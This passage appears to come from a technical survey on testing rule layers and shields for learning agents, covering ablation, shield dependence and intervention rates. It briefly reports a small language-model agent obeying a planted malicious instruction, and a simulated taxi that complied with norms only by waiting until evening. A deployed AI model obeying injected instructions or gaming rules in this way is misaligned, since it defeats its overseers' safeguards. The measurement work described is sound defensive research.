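Under the hungry policy, the layer prevented about 1.70 ghosts per game from being eaten, a reduction of 98%. Under the safe policy, it prevented 0.047 per game, or about one ghost in every 21 games. The rules, the reasoner and the maze were the same, but the effect was 36 times as large with the hungry policy. A figure for the layer's effect therefore means little unless the policy is specified. With the layer on, the two policies behaved almost identically.

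The layer had no clear effect on wins. If we treat the batches as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change in win rate runs from −2.7 to +2.3 percentage points under the hungry policy and from −1.6 to +3.4 under the safe one. The safe policy won nearly one percentage point more games with the layer on, as Neufeld and colleagues point out, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

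The hungry policy's score fell by about 398 points. Each ghost is worth 200 points, so the 1.70 uneaten ghosts account for about 339 of those points. The other 59 or so may reflect longer routes, since each move loses a point. The layer adds little computing time. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, and at most 97 milliseconds.

The layer may have applied its rule correctly even when Pac-Man still ate a ghost, because some positions leave him without a permitted move. Neufeld and colleagues prove that there are only two kinds of such position: a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side, and a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. Nearly all the violations they examined happened in positions of the first kind. The layer checks one move at a time, so it cannot steer Pac-Man away from these positions in advance.

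The test requires the same policy in both conditions, but the policies behind the "on" and "off" rows may not be strictly identical. Neufeld and colleagues mention that rewards collected under some of their other norm bases affected the learner, so the policy may have adapted to the layer. The main contrast is far too large for this to overturn, but small differences in wins or score are less reliable.

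The same dependence on the policy appears with language models. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a customer-service benchmark's requirements from 52% to 20%. A rule layer has fewer violations to prevent with the newer model, so an ablation result can go out of date when a developer upgrades the model, even if the rules stay the same.

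### A rule that costs almost every game

Neufeld and colleagues also tried to stop Pac-Man from eating ghosts by preventing the ghosts from becoming scared. Their "cautious" norm base keeps the original ban and adds a rule against entering the cells that hold power pellets. Pac-Man can still win in principle, because he doesn't need the power pellets to clear the maze. Under this norm base, the hungry policy ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but it won only 13.9% of them, and its average score fell to 28.

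They give two reasons. The first is that the forbidden cells act like walls, creating four more dead ends where ghosts can trap Pac-Man. He could escape by eating the power pellet, but the rule takes precedence over the policy, so he stays put and loses the game. The second is that the policy doesn't account for the rule, so it keeps recommending the blocked direction. The best remaining option is sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man then stands still until something in the game changes, by which time a ghost may have reached him.

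The over-cautious version of the rule bans Pac-Man from whole regions around the power pellets. Some ordinary food lies inside these regions, so winning is impossible, and Pac-Man lost every game.

The cautious norm base did the least harm. It saved 0.043 more ghosts per game than the plain ban, but its win rate was 77 percentage points lower. A control that blocks moves at random would be informative here, because any rule that blocks moves can leave the agent stuck if its policy doesn't account for the blocking.

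### The evacuation agent

Chance affects every game in the Pac-Man tests. Kekatos and colleagues removed this noise by testing their medical-evacuation layer with a deterministic planner, so that enforcement was the only difference between the runs. The planner has to deliver an urgent casualty's record to a medical facility. It has the transit times and the available tools, but not the rules about who may receive the record. If the layer refuses a call, the planner reads the reason. It tries the next facility if the location is wrong, or requests an authorisation if one is missing and tries again.

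Four factors varied at random across the 400 episodes: whether the fastest facility was off-limits, whether any permitted facility was within reach, whether command had already authorised the release, and whether the record contained protected identifiers.

| Measure | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% (72.6–80.9) | 0% (0–1.0) |
| Episodes with a delivery | 100% | 85.0% (81.2–88.2) |

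The layer refused at least one call in 308 episodes. In 248 of them (80.5%), the planner still found a permitted way to deliver the record. It abandoned the other 60, all of which had no permitted facility within reach. Another 19 episodes, for a total of 79, also had no such facility, but the planner did not abandon them, presumably because the record contained nothing that the rules protected. Enforcement typically added two tool calls and one round of planning.

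Whether the layer helped or hurt the mission depends on how we define success. The layer reduced deliveries by 15 percentage points, but 308 of the 400 deliveries without it broke a rule. If only lawful deliveries count, the layer raised success from 23% to 85%. A report should give both success rates, because a commander who needs the casualty treated and an official who has to protect the record may care about different ones.

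These percentages reflect the experiment's design. Kekatos and colleagues deliberately withheld the rules from the planner and chose how often a permitted facility would be missing. The high recovery rate also depends on the planner's ability to act on refusals. If it had stopped at the first refusal, only the 92 episodes without one would have ended in a delivery.

Hong and colleagues found no such loss of task success in their experiments with language-model agents. When the rules were only in the prompt, between 20% and 78% of runs broke requirements that simple symbolic checks could have enforced. With the checks in place, these violations disappeared, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal gives the agent a chance to correct itself when it would otherwise have finished with the wrong result. The evacuation agent could often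 correct itself too, but some of its missions had no lawful solution. How much a rule layer reduces task success therefore depends partly on how many such missions the test set contains.

Kekatos and colleagues also replaced the planner with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, in a much smaller trial. With a malicious instruction planted in its input, the model reached the prohibited state in 6 of 12 episodes without the layer (95% interval 25.4% to 74.6%) and in 0 of 12 with it (0% to 24.2%). Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 75 percentage points for the reduction. So the layer very probably helped, but the trial was too small to show whether it prevented a modest share of violations or most of them. Without the planted instruction, the counts were 1 of 12 without the layer and 0 of 12 with it, which is no evidence of an effect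 either way.

### When switching the layer off changes nothing

If the results are the same with the layer on and off, the policy may already comply with the rules, the test may never have triggered them, or the layer may not have been connected. The outcomes alone don't show which explanation is correct.

A disconnected layer is the easiest problem to rule out. The scripted policy that always proposes a forbidden action should behave differently when the tester switches the layer on. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) applies a stricter check to a small trained add-on for code-writing models. With the same seed, the output had to change when the add-on was on and return to the original, byte for byte, when it was off. *Guardrails Between Agents* includes a similar check in its study plan. One of its experiments let victims and witnesses report crimes from anywhere instead of only at a station.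 If reports per crime did not rise, the test was to be declared invalid rather than recorded as a negative result.

Next, the tester should count how often the conditions of each rule held. Without the layer, the random Pac-Man agent ate only 0.014 ghosts per game, fewer than the safe policy, although it has learned no restraint. It lost every game, and probably seldom survived long enough to eat a power pellet and then catch a ghost. Its low count therefore doesn't show whether it would obey the rule. Similarly, the stricter setting in the evacuation experiment, which also refuses presumed violations, gave the same results as the default because none of the 400 episodes produced a presumed violation. Kekatos and colleagues rightly attribute this to the scenario and draw no conclusion about the settings.

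If the layer works and the rules' conditions often held, the policy may already comply without it. That result applies only to this policy in the situations tested. The layer could still matter after retraining or in rarer situations, so the test is worth repeating with a weaker policy. Neufeld and colleagues found that an agent with less training encountered an unusual case that the better-trained agent never did.

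The layer may also change decisions while barely affecting the chosen measure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case. In its Evade domain, an agent with limited vision has to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. The agent can also use a turn to scan the whole grid. Agents that trained and played with a shield earned only slightly more reward than agents without one.

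Carr and colleagues looked at individual situations to find out why. The shield often left all the agent's options open, and when it did block a move, there was usually an equally good alternative. At one point it ruled out going south, and the agent went east instead. Later it ruled out both directions, and the agent scanned instead. Taking a blocked move was also unlikely to end in a collision. The shield therefore did change decisions in Evade, even though it barely affected the average reward.

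This shield guarantees that the agent never takes an avoidable risk of collision, however small, and reward was a poor measure of that. A tester will seldom see the difference between a small risk and none in a few evaluation episodes. To detect it, the tester would need to measure collisions over many more episodes or count the decisions the shield changed.

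## When the learned policy was trained with the layer in place

Switching a rule layer off shows how a particular policy behaves without it. If that policy was trained with the layer on, it may do worse alone than a policy that never had a layer, because it never learned to avoid the actions the layer blocked. The ablation then mixes the effect of the rules with the policy's dependence on them.

### Why a blocked action can look safe

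Many game-playing agents, Pac-Man among them, learn their estimates of future reward by a method called Q-learning. After each step, the program corrects its estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The constant α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The update applies only to the action the agent executed, so if a layer always blocks action a in situation s, the agent never finds out what a leads to there.

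Suppose a snake in an arcade game reaches a crossing where the left corridor ends in a collision worth −100. The left corridor looks like others that contained apples, so the neural network values it at 60, compared with 45 for the right one. The snake always goes right when the layer is on, but goes left and crashes when it is off. A snake that had learned without the layer would have crashed there a few times, and its estimate for the left corridor would have dropped well below 45.

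A post-shield can cause a worse error if the training software credits the proposed action with the reward that followed its replacement. A dangerous proposal then gets the same credit as the safe action that the shield substituted.

### Crossing training with execution

To separate a policy's dependence on the layer from the effect of the rules, the tester trains one policy with the layer and one without, then runs each policy with and without it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) did this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a two-player version of Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. As the snake approaches a crossing, the shield computes the risk that each corridor leads to a collision within the next 15 steps. It blocks any corridor with a risk above 1%, but if every corridor exceeds that limit,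 it allows the safest one.

The rewards encouraged the agent to cut off its opponent, so it often took risks. Two more versions trained with an "informed" shield, which also deducted 100 points for each action it blocked. One used the same 1% threshold, and the other blocked only corridors with a risk above 50%. After 270,000 training steps, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

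| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 | 184 |

The same shield appears to add 43 or 208 wins per 1,000 games, depending on how the policy learned. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different situations. An agent that trained with the shield would lose about 208 wins if the shield failed, while an agent that trained without it would gain about 43 if designers added it afterwards. For designers choosing between using a shield throughout and never using one, the relevant totals are 906 and 870 wins, a gain of only 36.

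The policy's dependence on the shield can be written as

D = (W_trained with, on − W_trained with, off) − (W_trained without, on − W_trained without, off)

where W is the number of wins. For the plain shield, D is 208 − 43 = 165. If the shield made the same difference to both policies, D would be zero.

Nearly all of this dependence comes from the games played without a shield, where the policy trained with one won 172 fewer games than the policy trained without one. With the shield on, the gap was only seven games. A tester who looked only at shielded games would think the two policies were about equally good. The training records are even more misleading, because every agent trained with a shield earned more reward during training than the agent trained without one.

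If the games are independent, the 95% interval for D runs from about 122 to 208. This interval accounts only for chance during the games. Each row appears to come from a single trained policy, and another training run might have produced a better or worse one. A claim about training would need results from repeated training runs.

With the strict threshold, the penalties recovered only 78 of the 172 lost wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from because they punish a move that might lead to a collision later, rather than the move that immediately causes one. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield probably still needs it after training.

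*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a similar experiment in a small Pac-Man game, where penalties had a larger effect. The maze measured five cells by three and held one ghost. During training, the normative supervisor checked the agent's actions but didn't block any. The agent received a penalty for each forbidden action, and the learner tracked these penalties separately from the game score. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 test games with and without the supervisor blocking moves.

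| Training | Supervisor in use | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Off | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Score only | On | 46.6% | 0 |
| Score and penalties | Off | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Score and penalties | On | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The supervisor prevented six times as many ghosts from being eaten under the policy that had learned only from the score as under the policy that had learned from penalties. It also lowered the first policy's win rate by 22 percentage points, whereas the second won slightly more often with the supervisor on. This fits the case of the "cautious" Pac-Man, which got stuck because its policy kept selecting moves that the rules forbade.

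Penalties may have worked better here because Pac-Man could make a forbidden move during training and experience the consequences, while the snake received a penalty for a move it never made. "Trained with the layer" can therefore mean that the layer blocked actions, penalised them or did both, and a report should specify which.

### Removing the layer gradually

A designer may want a shield to protect an agent early in training without the agent coming to depend on it. Carr and colleagues tried two ways of removing the shield in their six simulated tasks. In both, the agent first learned with the shield for 1,000 episodes. They then either switched the shield off at once or applied it at each decision with a probability that they reduced from 1 to 0. The agent kept learning throughout, so it could then experience the results of actions that the shield used to block.

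| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The caption describes these figures as violations per episode, but it also states that an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be counts over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. On that reading, the agent that never had a shield broke the safety requirement in about 20% of episodes after learning, compared with 10% when the shield was removed suddenly and 0.1% when it was removed gradually.

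These results seem to contradict the Snake experiment, in which training with a shield made the unshielded policy worse. One likely reason is that Könighofer and colleagues tested their policies immediately after removing the shield, whereas Carr and colleagues let theirs keep learning. The tasks also differ. In one of Carr's mazes, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. A shield can thus hide dangers from the learner, but it can also keep the learner alive long enough to find the goal. Which effect matters more depends on how hard the goal is to find.

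The count of five after gradual removal is impressive, but if p has not quite reached zero, the shield is still preventing some violations. A tester should explicitly set p to zero and freeze the policy before counting.

The schedule can also follow the agent's progress. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a teacher takes over from a student that is learning to change lanes on a motorway. The threshold for taking over loosens as the student's recent driving becomes safer, partly because frequent interventions could make the student depend on the teacher. The teacher is a learned policy, so the study doesn't test explicit rules, but a designer could use the same kind of schedule with a rule layer.

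### Rewards that the rules let through

A rule layer can also influence training through the rewards it allows the agent to collect. Neufeld and colleagues tested two Pac-Man norm bases in which breaking the ban on eating ghosts permits Pac-Man to eat more of them. Under the "all-or-nothing" version, once he has eaten a ghost, he may eat any others for the rest of the game. Under the "switch" version, he may then eat only ghosts of the same colour as the one he ate.

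| Norm base | Violations in 1,000 games | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ban | 43 | 43 |
| All-or-nothing | 55 | 97 |
| Switch | 57 | 68 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, 42 of the 97 ghosts were legal to eat because Pac-Man had already broken the ban in that game, so the layer's count of violations leaves them out. Under the switch rule, Pac-Man used the permission in 11 games.

The permissions explain why Pac-Man ate more ghosts than the violation count suggests, but not why violations increased. Neufeld and colleagues attribute that increase to learning. Under the plain ban, he rarely gained points from eating a ghost, so the reward hardly affected the policy. The permissions let him collect that reward more often, which drew him towards positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable.

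This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The all-or-nothing version produced 12 more violations than the plain ban, and a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −7 to 31, so it could be due to chance. A better test would run one frozen policy under both norm bases. If the violations rose only when the policy could learn from the extra ghosts, learning would be the likely cause. As a remedy, Neufeld and colleagues suggest stopping the learner from collecting rewards that result from a violation.

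### Training a policy to need fewer corrections

Instead of removing the layer, a designer can make the policy pay for relying on it. Wang (2027), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, does this for the heating of simulated buildings, where an action counts as a violation if a model predicts that it will take the temperature outside a comfort band. Two layers correct each proposed action. A projection moves it to the nearest setting that should respect the band, and a guard then keeps it close to combinations of settings found in a log of safe operation. Training minimises

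L + λ(I − B)

where L is the ordinary training loss, I is the average size of the projection's corrections, and B is a budget for them. The multiplier λ rises while the corrections exceed the budget and falls when they are below it, but never below zero.

Wang's main example is a policy with about 400 parameters, built around a small quantum circuit. With both layers on, the new training reduced the total size of the corrections from 0.329 to 0.261. The reduction came almost entirely from the guard, whose corrections fell from 0.189 to 0.123. The projection's corrections, which the budget was supposed to limit, fell only from 0.140 to 0.138. As Wang points out, a policy can need less correction from the guard without having learned the limits that the projection enforces.

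Runs with the guard off provide stronger evidence. With it off, the new training reduced the violations in the policy's own proposals by 0.333 and the projection's corrections by 0.184, so it had changed the policy itself. But the projection was still on, so these runs don't show how the policy would behave with both layers off.

The guard-off runs also showed that a policy can need only small corrections and still depend on them completely. A conventional neural network with about 6,900 parameters needed the smallest total correction of all the controllers, 0.229. It used an average of 586 kWh per episode with the guard on, but its energy use reached 2.6 million kWh with the guard off. The policy had been trained using a learned model of energy use, and training had led it to combinations of settings for which that model was badly wrong.

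Corrections can also make the measured outcome worse. In the guarded runs, the executed actions had larger predicted comfort violations than the original proposals for every learned policy. For the quantum policy after the new training, the predicted violation was 0.305 for the executed actions and 0.043 for the proposals. The guard may have reduced comfort to avoid harmful combinations of equipment settings, so a tester would need a separate measure of what it protects.

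Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, take the opposite approach and accept that the policy will always have its layer. Their four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first train a safety filter, then train the playing policy with the filter correcting its actions, and keep the same filter for the matches. Training does not penalize the policy for corrections, but the policy learns how the robot moves when the filter corrects its actions.

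For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained policies without the filter by four other methods and tested each policy with and without it. In the version where both robots attack, adding the filter raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22 percentage points and changed win rates by at most seven. The policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games, and the best of the others won 56.0%. In a second version, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut one policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. The researchers explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting them.

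A tester who adds a layer to a policy trained without one may therefore overestimate how much the rules reduce performance. However, these results fill only three of the four cells in the training-by-execution table, because Wu and colleagues report no matches in which their own policy plays without its filter. Its dependence on the filter is therefore unknown. The policy was trained on the results of the filter's corrections, and Wu and colleagues argue that it learned tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections, but only matches without the filter would show how safely it plays alone.

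Win rates in their experiment also varied between training runs. They trained each method five times, and the win rates of the best method without a filter had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. With that much variation, one policy per cell could not reliably reveal a difference as small as the 43 wins per 1,000 games in Snake.

### Norms that apply only during training

Some designers enforce norms only through training. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler write each norm as a formula that describes its violation and turn the formula into a small state machine. The machine tracks the Pac-Man game and deducts points from the learner's reward whenever a violation occurs. After training, no component blocks Pac-Man's moves, so there is no layer to switch off. The policy still receives the machines' states as inputs,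 which help it keep track of obligations with deadlines.

They tested the ban on eating ghosts in a maze with 55 food pellets and two power pellets, using two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. For each algorithm, they trained 20 policies with the penalties and ran each for 10,000 games. DQN policies with no norms ate 3.71 ghosts per game, and those with the ban ate 0.009. For PPO, the figures were 3.64 and 0.005. The ban lowered the average score from about 1,490 to 869 for DQN and from 1,498 to 839 for PPO, but both algorithms won more games with the ban.

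This comparison is the training-time equivalent of an ablation. It shows that the norms changed what the agents learned, but not which individual decisions the norms changed. With a run-time layer, the tester can remove the restrictions and see what the same policy would have done. Here the tester can only compare the policy with a different one, which may differ from it in every situation.

The tester can still vary the norms and retrain. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler ran 100 training trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. As the penalty for eating a ghost rose, violations and the score both fell, then levelled off. A steady trend like this makes it less likely that a difference between two training runs was due to chance. In the smaller game, Neufeld made the opposite change by adding an explicit permission to eat the ghost. The retrained agents ate 0.851 ghosts per game, the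 same number as the agent that had never learned the norm.

Retraining can also reveal effects that the rules don't specify. When Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the DQN policies ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, slightly more than without any norms. The PPO policies ate only 0.73, down from 1.82 without norms. According to the paper, this is probably because PPO had trouble distinguishing the two ghosts using the features it received, so the ban on orange ghosts also made it eat fewer blue ones.

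## Counting the decisions the layer alters

Ablation and retraining show how an agent's overall behaviour changes, but they don't show which individual decisions the rules changed. The tester has to count interventions to find those. Testers usually report the result as an intervention rate, but that term is used for several different quantities.

### The formula

Stolz and colleagues define the rate for a shielded vehicle controller as

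IR(π̃_θ) = E_{x ∼ d} [ 𝟙( π_θ(x) ∉ c_φ(x) ) ]

- x is the situation, here the vehicle's position, speed and heading.
- π_θ is the learned policy, θ stands for its learned parameters, and π_θ(x) is the action it proposes in situation x.
- c_φ(x) is the set of actions that the shield permits in x. The symbol φ stands for what the shield assumes: the available actions, how the vehicle moves, and which situations are safe.
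- 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The symbol ∉ means "is not in", so a proposal scores 1 when the shield forbids it.
- π̃_θ is the policy and the shield acting together.
- d is the distribution of situations that arise when π̃_θ is in control, and E is the average over that distribution.

To estimate how often the layer changes the agent's action, the tester divides the number of proposed actions that the rules forbid by the total number of decisions logged in shielded runs. This equals the share of changed actions only because the shield leaves every permitted proposal alone. The two can still differ when the rules forbid every action, as when ghosts surround Pac-Man, because the agent may then execute its forbidden proposal anyway. The tester should list such decisions separately.

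If the policy chooses at random, the tester can replace the 0 or 1 with the total probability the policy gives to forbidden actions. Suppose the policy would go north with probability 0.05 in each of 1,000 similar situations, and the layer always blocks north. The expected number of interventions is 50, but a count based on one random draw per situation could easily be 40 or 60. Cano Córdoba's definition counts blocking any action of non-zero probability as interference, so by that definition the layer interferes in all 1,000 situations.

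### Four counts from one run

In an invented example, a warehouse robot has a rule against entering an aisle with a person in it, and a tester logs 1,000 of its decisions. The rule layer checks only decisions about where to drive, so it ignores the 100 decisions about lifting shelves. In 420 of the other 900, the rule forbids at least one aisle, and in 60 of those the robot would have entered a forbidden aisle without the layer. When the tester simulates these 60 entries, the robot comes within a metre of a person in nine, and in the other 51 the person walks away in time.

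| What the tester counts | Decisions | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The software consulted the layer | 900 | 90% |
| The layer removed at least one option | 420 | 42% |
| The layer changed the action | 60 | 6% |
| The layer changed the outcome | 9 | 0.9% |

All four figures are correct, but only the third is the intervention rate. The second is closer to the ratio of allowed actions that *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports, which measures how much freedom a shield leaves the agent. The fourth depends on how the tester defines an outcome. If the tester measured delivery time instead of close encounters, all 60 detours might count.

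### What moves the number

The formula averages over situations from shielded runs, and the same policy can have a very different rate in situations from runs without the layer. Suppose a Pac-Man agent tries to eat a power pellet that the "cautious" norm base forbids. With the layer on, the agent stays beside the pellet and proposes the same forbidden move 30 times in a game of 200 decisions, a rate of 15%. If the layer only logs its verdicts, the agent eats the pellet at the first attempt and finishes in 171 decisions, a rate of 0.6%. The first rate measures how often the layer intervenes when it is on, and the second measures how often the policy breaks the rules when nothing stops it. The rate can also be lower with the layer on, if the layer keeps the agent out of areas where it would propose many forbidden moves.

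The 30 refusals in this example all come from one obstacle. A tester can reduce the influence of a stuck agent by counting consecutive refusals of the same action under the same rule as one incident, and by reporting the share of episodes with at least one intervention. The raw count is still worth keeping because it shows that the agent got stuck.

In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced repeated interventions. Their learner balances a pole on a moving cart, and a backup controller takes over near the safety limits and steers the cart towards the centre. When the learner's target was also the centre, interventions became rarer as it learned. When the target was 10 or 20 centimetres away, the intervention rate fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. The continuing interventions partly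 reflect a conflict between the task and the safety mechanism, because the learner and the backup controller were steering the cart towards different places.

Ties between equally good actions can create false interventions, as random choice can, unless the policy breaks them in the same fixed order in both queries. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent give a post-shield a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. A tester could use such a list for the comparison. If north and east have the same estimated value under the policy and the layer blocks north, the switch to east is a real intervention, but it doesn't reduce the estimated value. Recording the difference in estimated value between the two actions distinguishes such cases from those where the layer replaces an action with one of lower estimated value.

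The rate also depends on where the designer sets the limits. In the cart experiment, a larger safety margin made the backup controller take over earlier. When Stolz and colleagues weakened their simulated vehicle's brakes and updated the shield to match, the vehicle needed more distance to stop, so the shield intervened more often even though the policy was the same.

Some layers have no clear boundary between intervening and not intervening. Cao and colleagues' own design executes a mixture of two actions:

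ã = (1 − λ) a_policy + λ a_safe

Here a_policy is the learner's proposal, a_safe is the backup controller's action, and λ rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its edge. If every step with λ above zero counted as an intervention, almost every decision would qualify, however slight the change. The average λ is more informative, as is the share of steps in which λ exceeds a threshold set beforehand. The same problem affects layers that adjust a steering angle or a force, so a tester should report the size of the corrections as well as their number.

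### Replaying one decision

The but-for test compares two actions, but the tester may also want to know what difference the change made. In a simulator, this is possible by replaying the decision on copies of the world:

1. Save the full state of the world and the agent at the moment of the decision, including the agent's memory and the random-number generator.
2. Execute the action that the layer allowed in one copy, and the policy's unrestricted choice in the other.
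3. Run both copies for the same number of steps, with the same random numbers for everything outside the agent.
4. Subtract the harm in the first copy from the harm in the second. If chance matters, repeat with other random numbers and average the differences.

The evacuation layer of Kekatos and colleagues already does part of this when it tries each call on a shadow copy of the world model. A tester could let the copy keep running before rolling it back. Kekatos and colleagues point out that the method needs a simulated world, which a monitor attached to a deployed system wouldn't have.

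For language-model agents, *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) compares matched branches of a conversation that share the same history up to one decision, so differences in how the agent reached that point don't affect the comparison.

The tester also has to decide what the agent does after the replayed decision. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study a planner that pushes a ball through a maze. They simulate each action's five pushes followed by ten steps of braking, and label the action a hazard if the ball touches a wall or an obstacle at any point. The label therefore shows whether braking immediately after the action would have prevented a collision, rather than what the planner would have done next.

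Whether the tester turns the layer off for one decision or for the rest of the run can reverse the result. Suppose a car needs 20 metres to stop, and its layer starts braking 50 metres from a cliff. If the tester cancels any one braking command and leaves the layer on for the rest of the run, the car still stops in time, which suggests that none of the commands mattered. But if the layer is off for the whole run, the car goes over the edge. If the tester instead compares the real run with copies that each turn the layer off for good at a different decision, every braking command is counted as preventing the same crash. Adding up the effects of single decisions therefore doesn't give the effect of the layer.

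### Effects that appear later

A replay that ends after one step misses any harm that takes longer to develop. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) makes a related criticism of the Pac-Man supervisor, which may let the agent choose a permitted action that later leads to an unavoidable violation.

The water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how this happens. The level has to stay below 100 litres. An open valve can add up to two litres a second, and there may be no outflow. Once switched, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds. Suppose a layer checks only one second ahead, and the policy opens the valve at 95 litres. The level can reach 97 litres after one second and 99 after two. Keeping the valve open for the third second could take the level to 101, but closing it would break the three-second rule. Opening the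 valve caused the problem, but the layer permitted it, so the log shows no intervention at that decision.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres to prevent later violations. This may look like over-blocking in a log, because opening the valve at 95 litres does no harm in the next second. A replay of at least three seconds, with the highest possible inflow and no outflow, would reveal the danger. The replay should therefore last as long as a violation can take to develop.

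Blocking a violation can also do harm later. Alcaraz points out that committing a violation immediately is sometimes better, because avoiding it makes a worse one inevitable. An intervention count would record the block as a success, and only a longer replay or an ablation could show the later harm.

A single intervention can also change many later decisions that don't count as interventions. When the evacuation layer refuses one hospital, the planner may send the casualty's record to another. If the layer permits every later call, the count for the whole mission is one, even though most of the later decisions would have been different without the refusal.

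### Counts and ablation in the evacuation study

Kekatos and colleagues report both refusals and violations without the layer, so the two methods can be compared on the same agent.

| Planner | Refusals with the layer on | Episodes with a violation when the layer was off |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | At least one in 308 of 400 episodes | 77.0%, or 308 of 400 |
| Language model, planted malicious instruction | 2.4 per episode | 6 of 12 |
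| Language model, no planted instruction | 4.6 per episode | 1 of 12 |

With the deterministic planner, the two methods agree exactly because the planner makes the same calls with and without the layer until the first refusal. If the layer refuses every call that would cause a violation and no others, the episodes with a refusal are the same ones that contain a violation when the layer is off. Unnecessary refusals in harmless episodes would have raised the number of episodes with a refusal above 308, and missed violations would have lowered it, although errors in both directions could cancel out.

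The agreement holds for episodes rather than individual calls. In many episodes, the layer refused the planner's first attempt because of the destination and a missing authorisation, then refused the next because the authorisation was still missing. Counting refused calls would therefore give a number well above 308.

For the language model, counting refusals and turning the layer off give opposite results. There were about 55 refusals in the 12 episodes without a planted instruction, compared with about 29 in the 12 episodes with one. Yet with the layer off, the model reached the prohibited state far less often without the instruction, in only 1 of 12 episodes. The sample is small, but the upper end of the 95% interval is still only about 35%, so most episodes without the instruction would probably have ended without reaching that state even with the layer off.

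Kekatos and colleagues describe these as refusals of intermediate calls that the planner can work around, and they acknowledge that most of the burden fell on episodes that would not have violated anything. The model may have raised the count by repeating refused calls or by trying alternatives that the layer also refused. Some calls may also have broken a rule without leading to the state that the experiment scored as a violation. The averages don't show which of these happened. To find out, a tester would group the refusals by episode, call and rule, then replay one from each group.

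Most of the layer's interventions occurred in ordinary episodes, but the ablation shows that more violations occur in attacked episodes without the layer. The count is therefore the right measure of how often the layer interferes, while the ablation is the right measure of how much harm it prevents.

### Interpreting a low or high rate

A low intervention rate has at least three possible explanations, and a high rate has two. To tell them apart, the tester needs to know whether the policy's proposed actions were harmful by a standard independent of the layer.

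| Rate | Possible explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The policy already complies | The rules' conditions often held, and the policy's proposals were harmless |
| Low | The norm base is too lax | The layer permitted harmful proposals |
| Low | The layer is idle | The rules' conditions never held, or a scripted forbidden action got through |
| High | The layer protects | Replays show that the blocked actions were harmful or too risky |
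| High | The layer over-blocks | Replays show that the blocked actions were safe |

The first explanation can be true by design. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a penalty for each intervention, which steers the policy away from actions that often trigger the layer. A policy may also comply in a way the designer didn't intend. Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi with a separate signal for violations, and in one version it learned to wait until evening, when the norms allowed it to drive fast, instead of going straight to its passenger. A layer checking this taxi would have nothing to block, even though the speed limit had changed when it drove.

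One harmless replay doesn't prove over-blocking. In the warehouse example, 51 of the 60 blocked entries would have ended without a close encounter, but only because the person happened to leave. Forbidding an entry may still have been right if the risk was high when the robot decided. Replaying each entry many times, with the person moving differently, would estimate that risk. Asif and colleagues similarly classify a refusal as correct if the policy in force prohibited the action and as over-refusal if the policy permitted it. This works for judging an agent's refusals, but testing whether the rules themselves are too strict requires a standard outside the norm base.

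Task performance doesn't reliably indicate how often the layer intervenes. When Krasowski and colleagues compared safety mechanisms and learning algorithms on a simulated quadrotor, lower intervention rates often went with higher rewards. Stolz and colleagues found that a lighter vehicle, or one with stronger acceleration, needed more interventions but earned similar or better rewards. The first comparison varied the learner and the second varied the vehicle, so neither relationship is a general rule.

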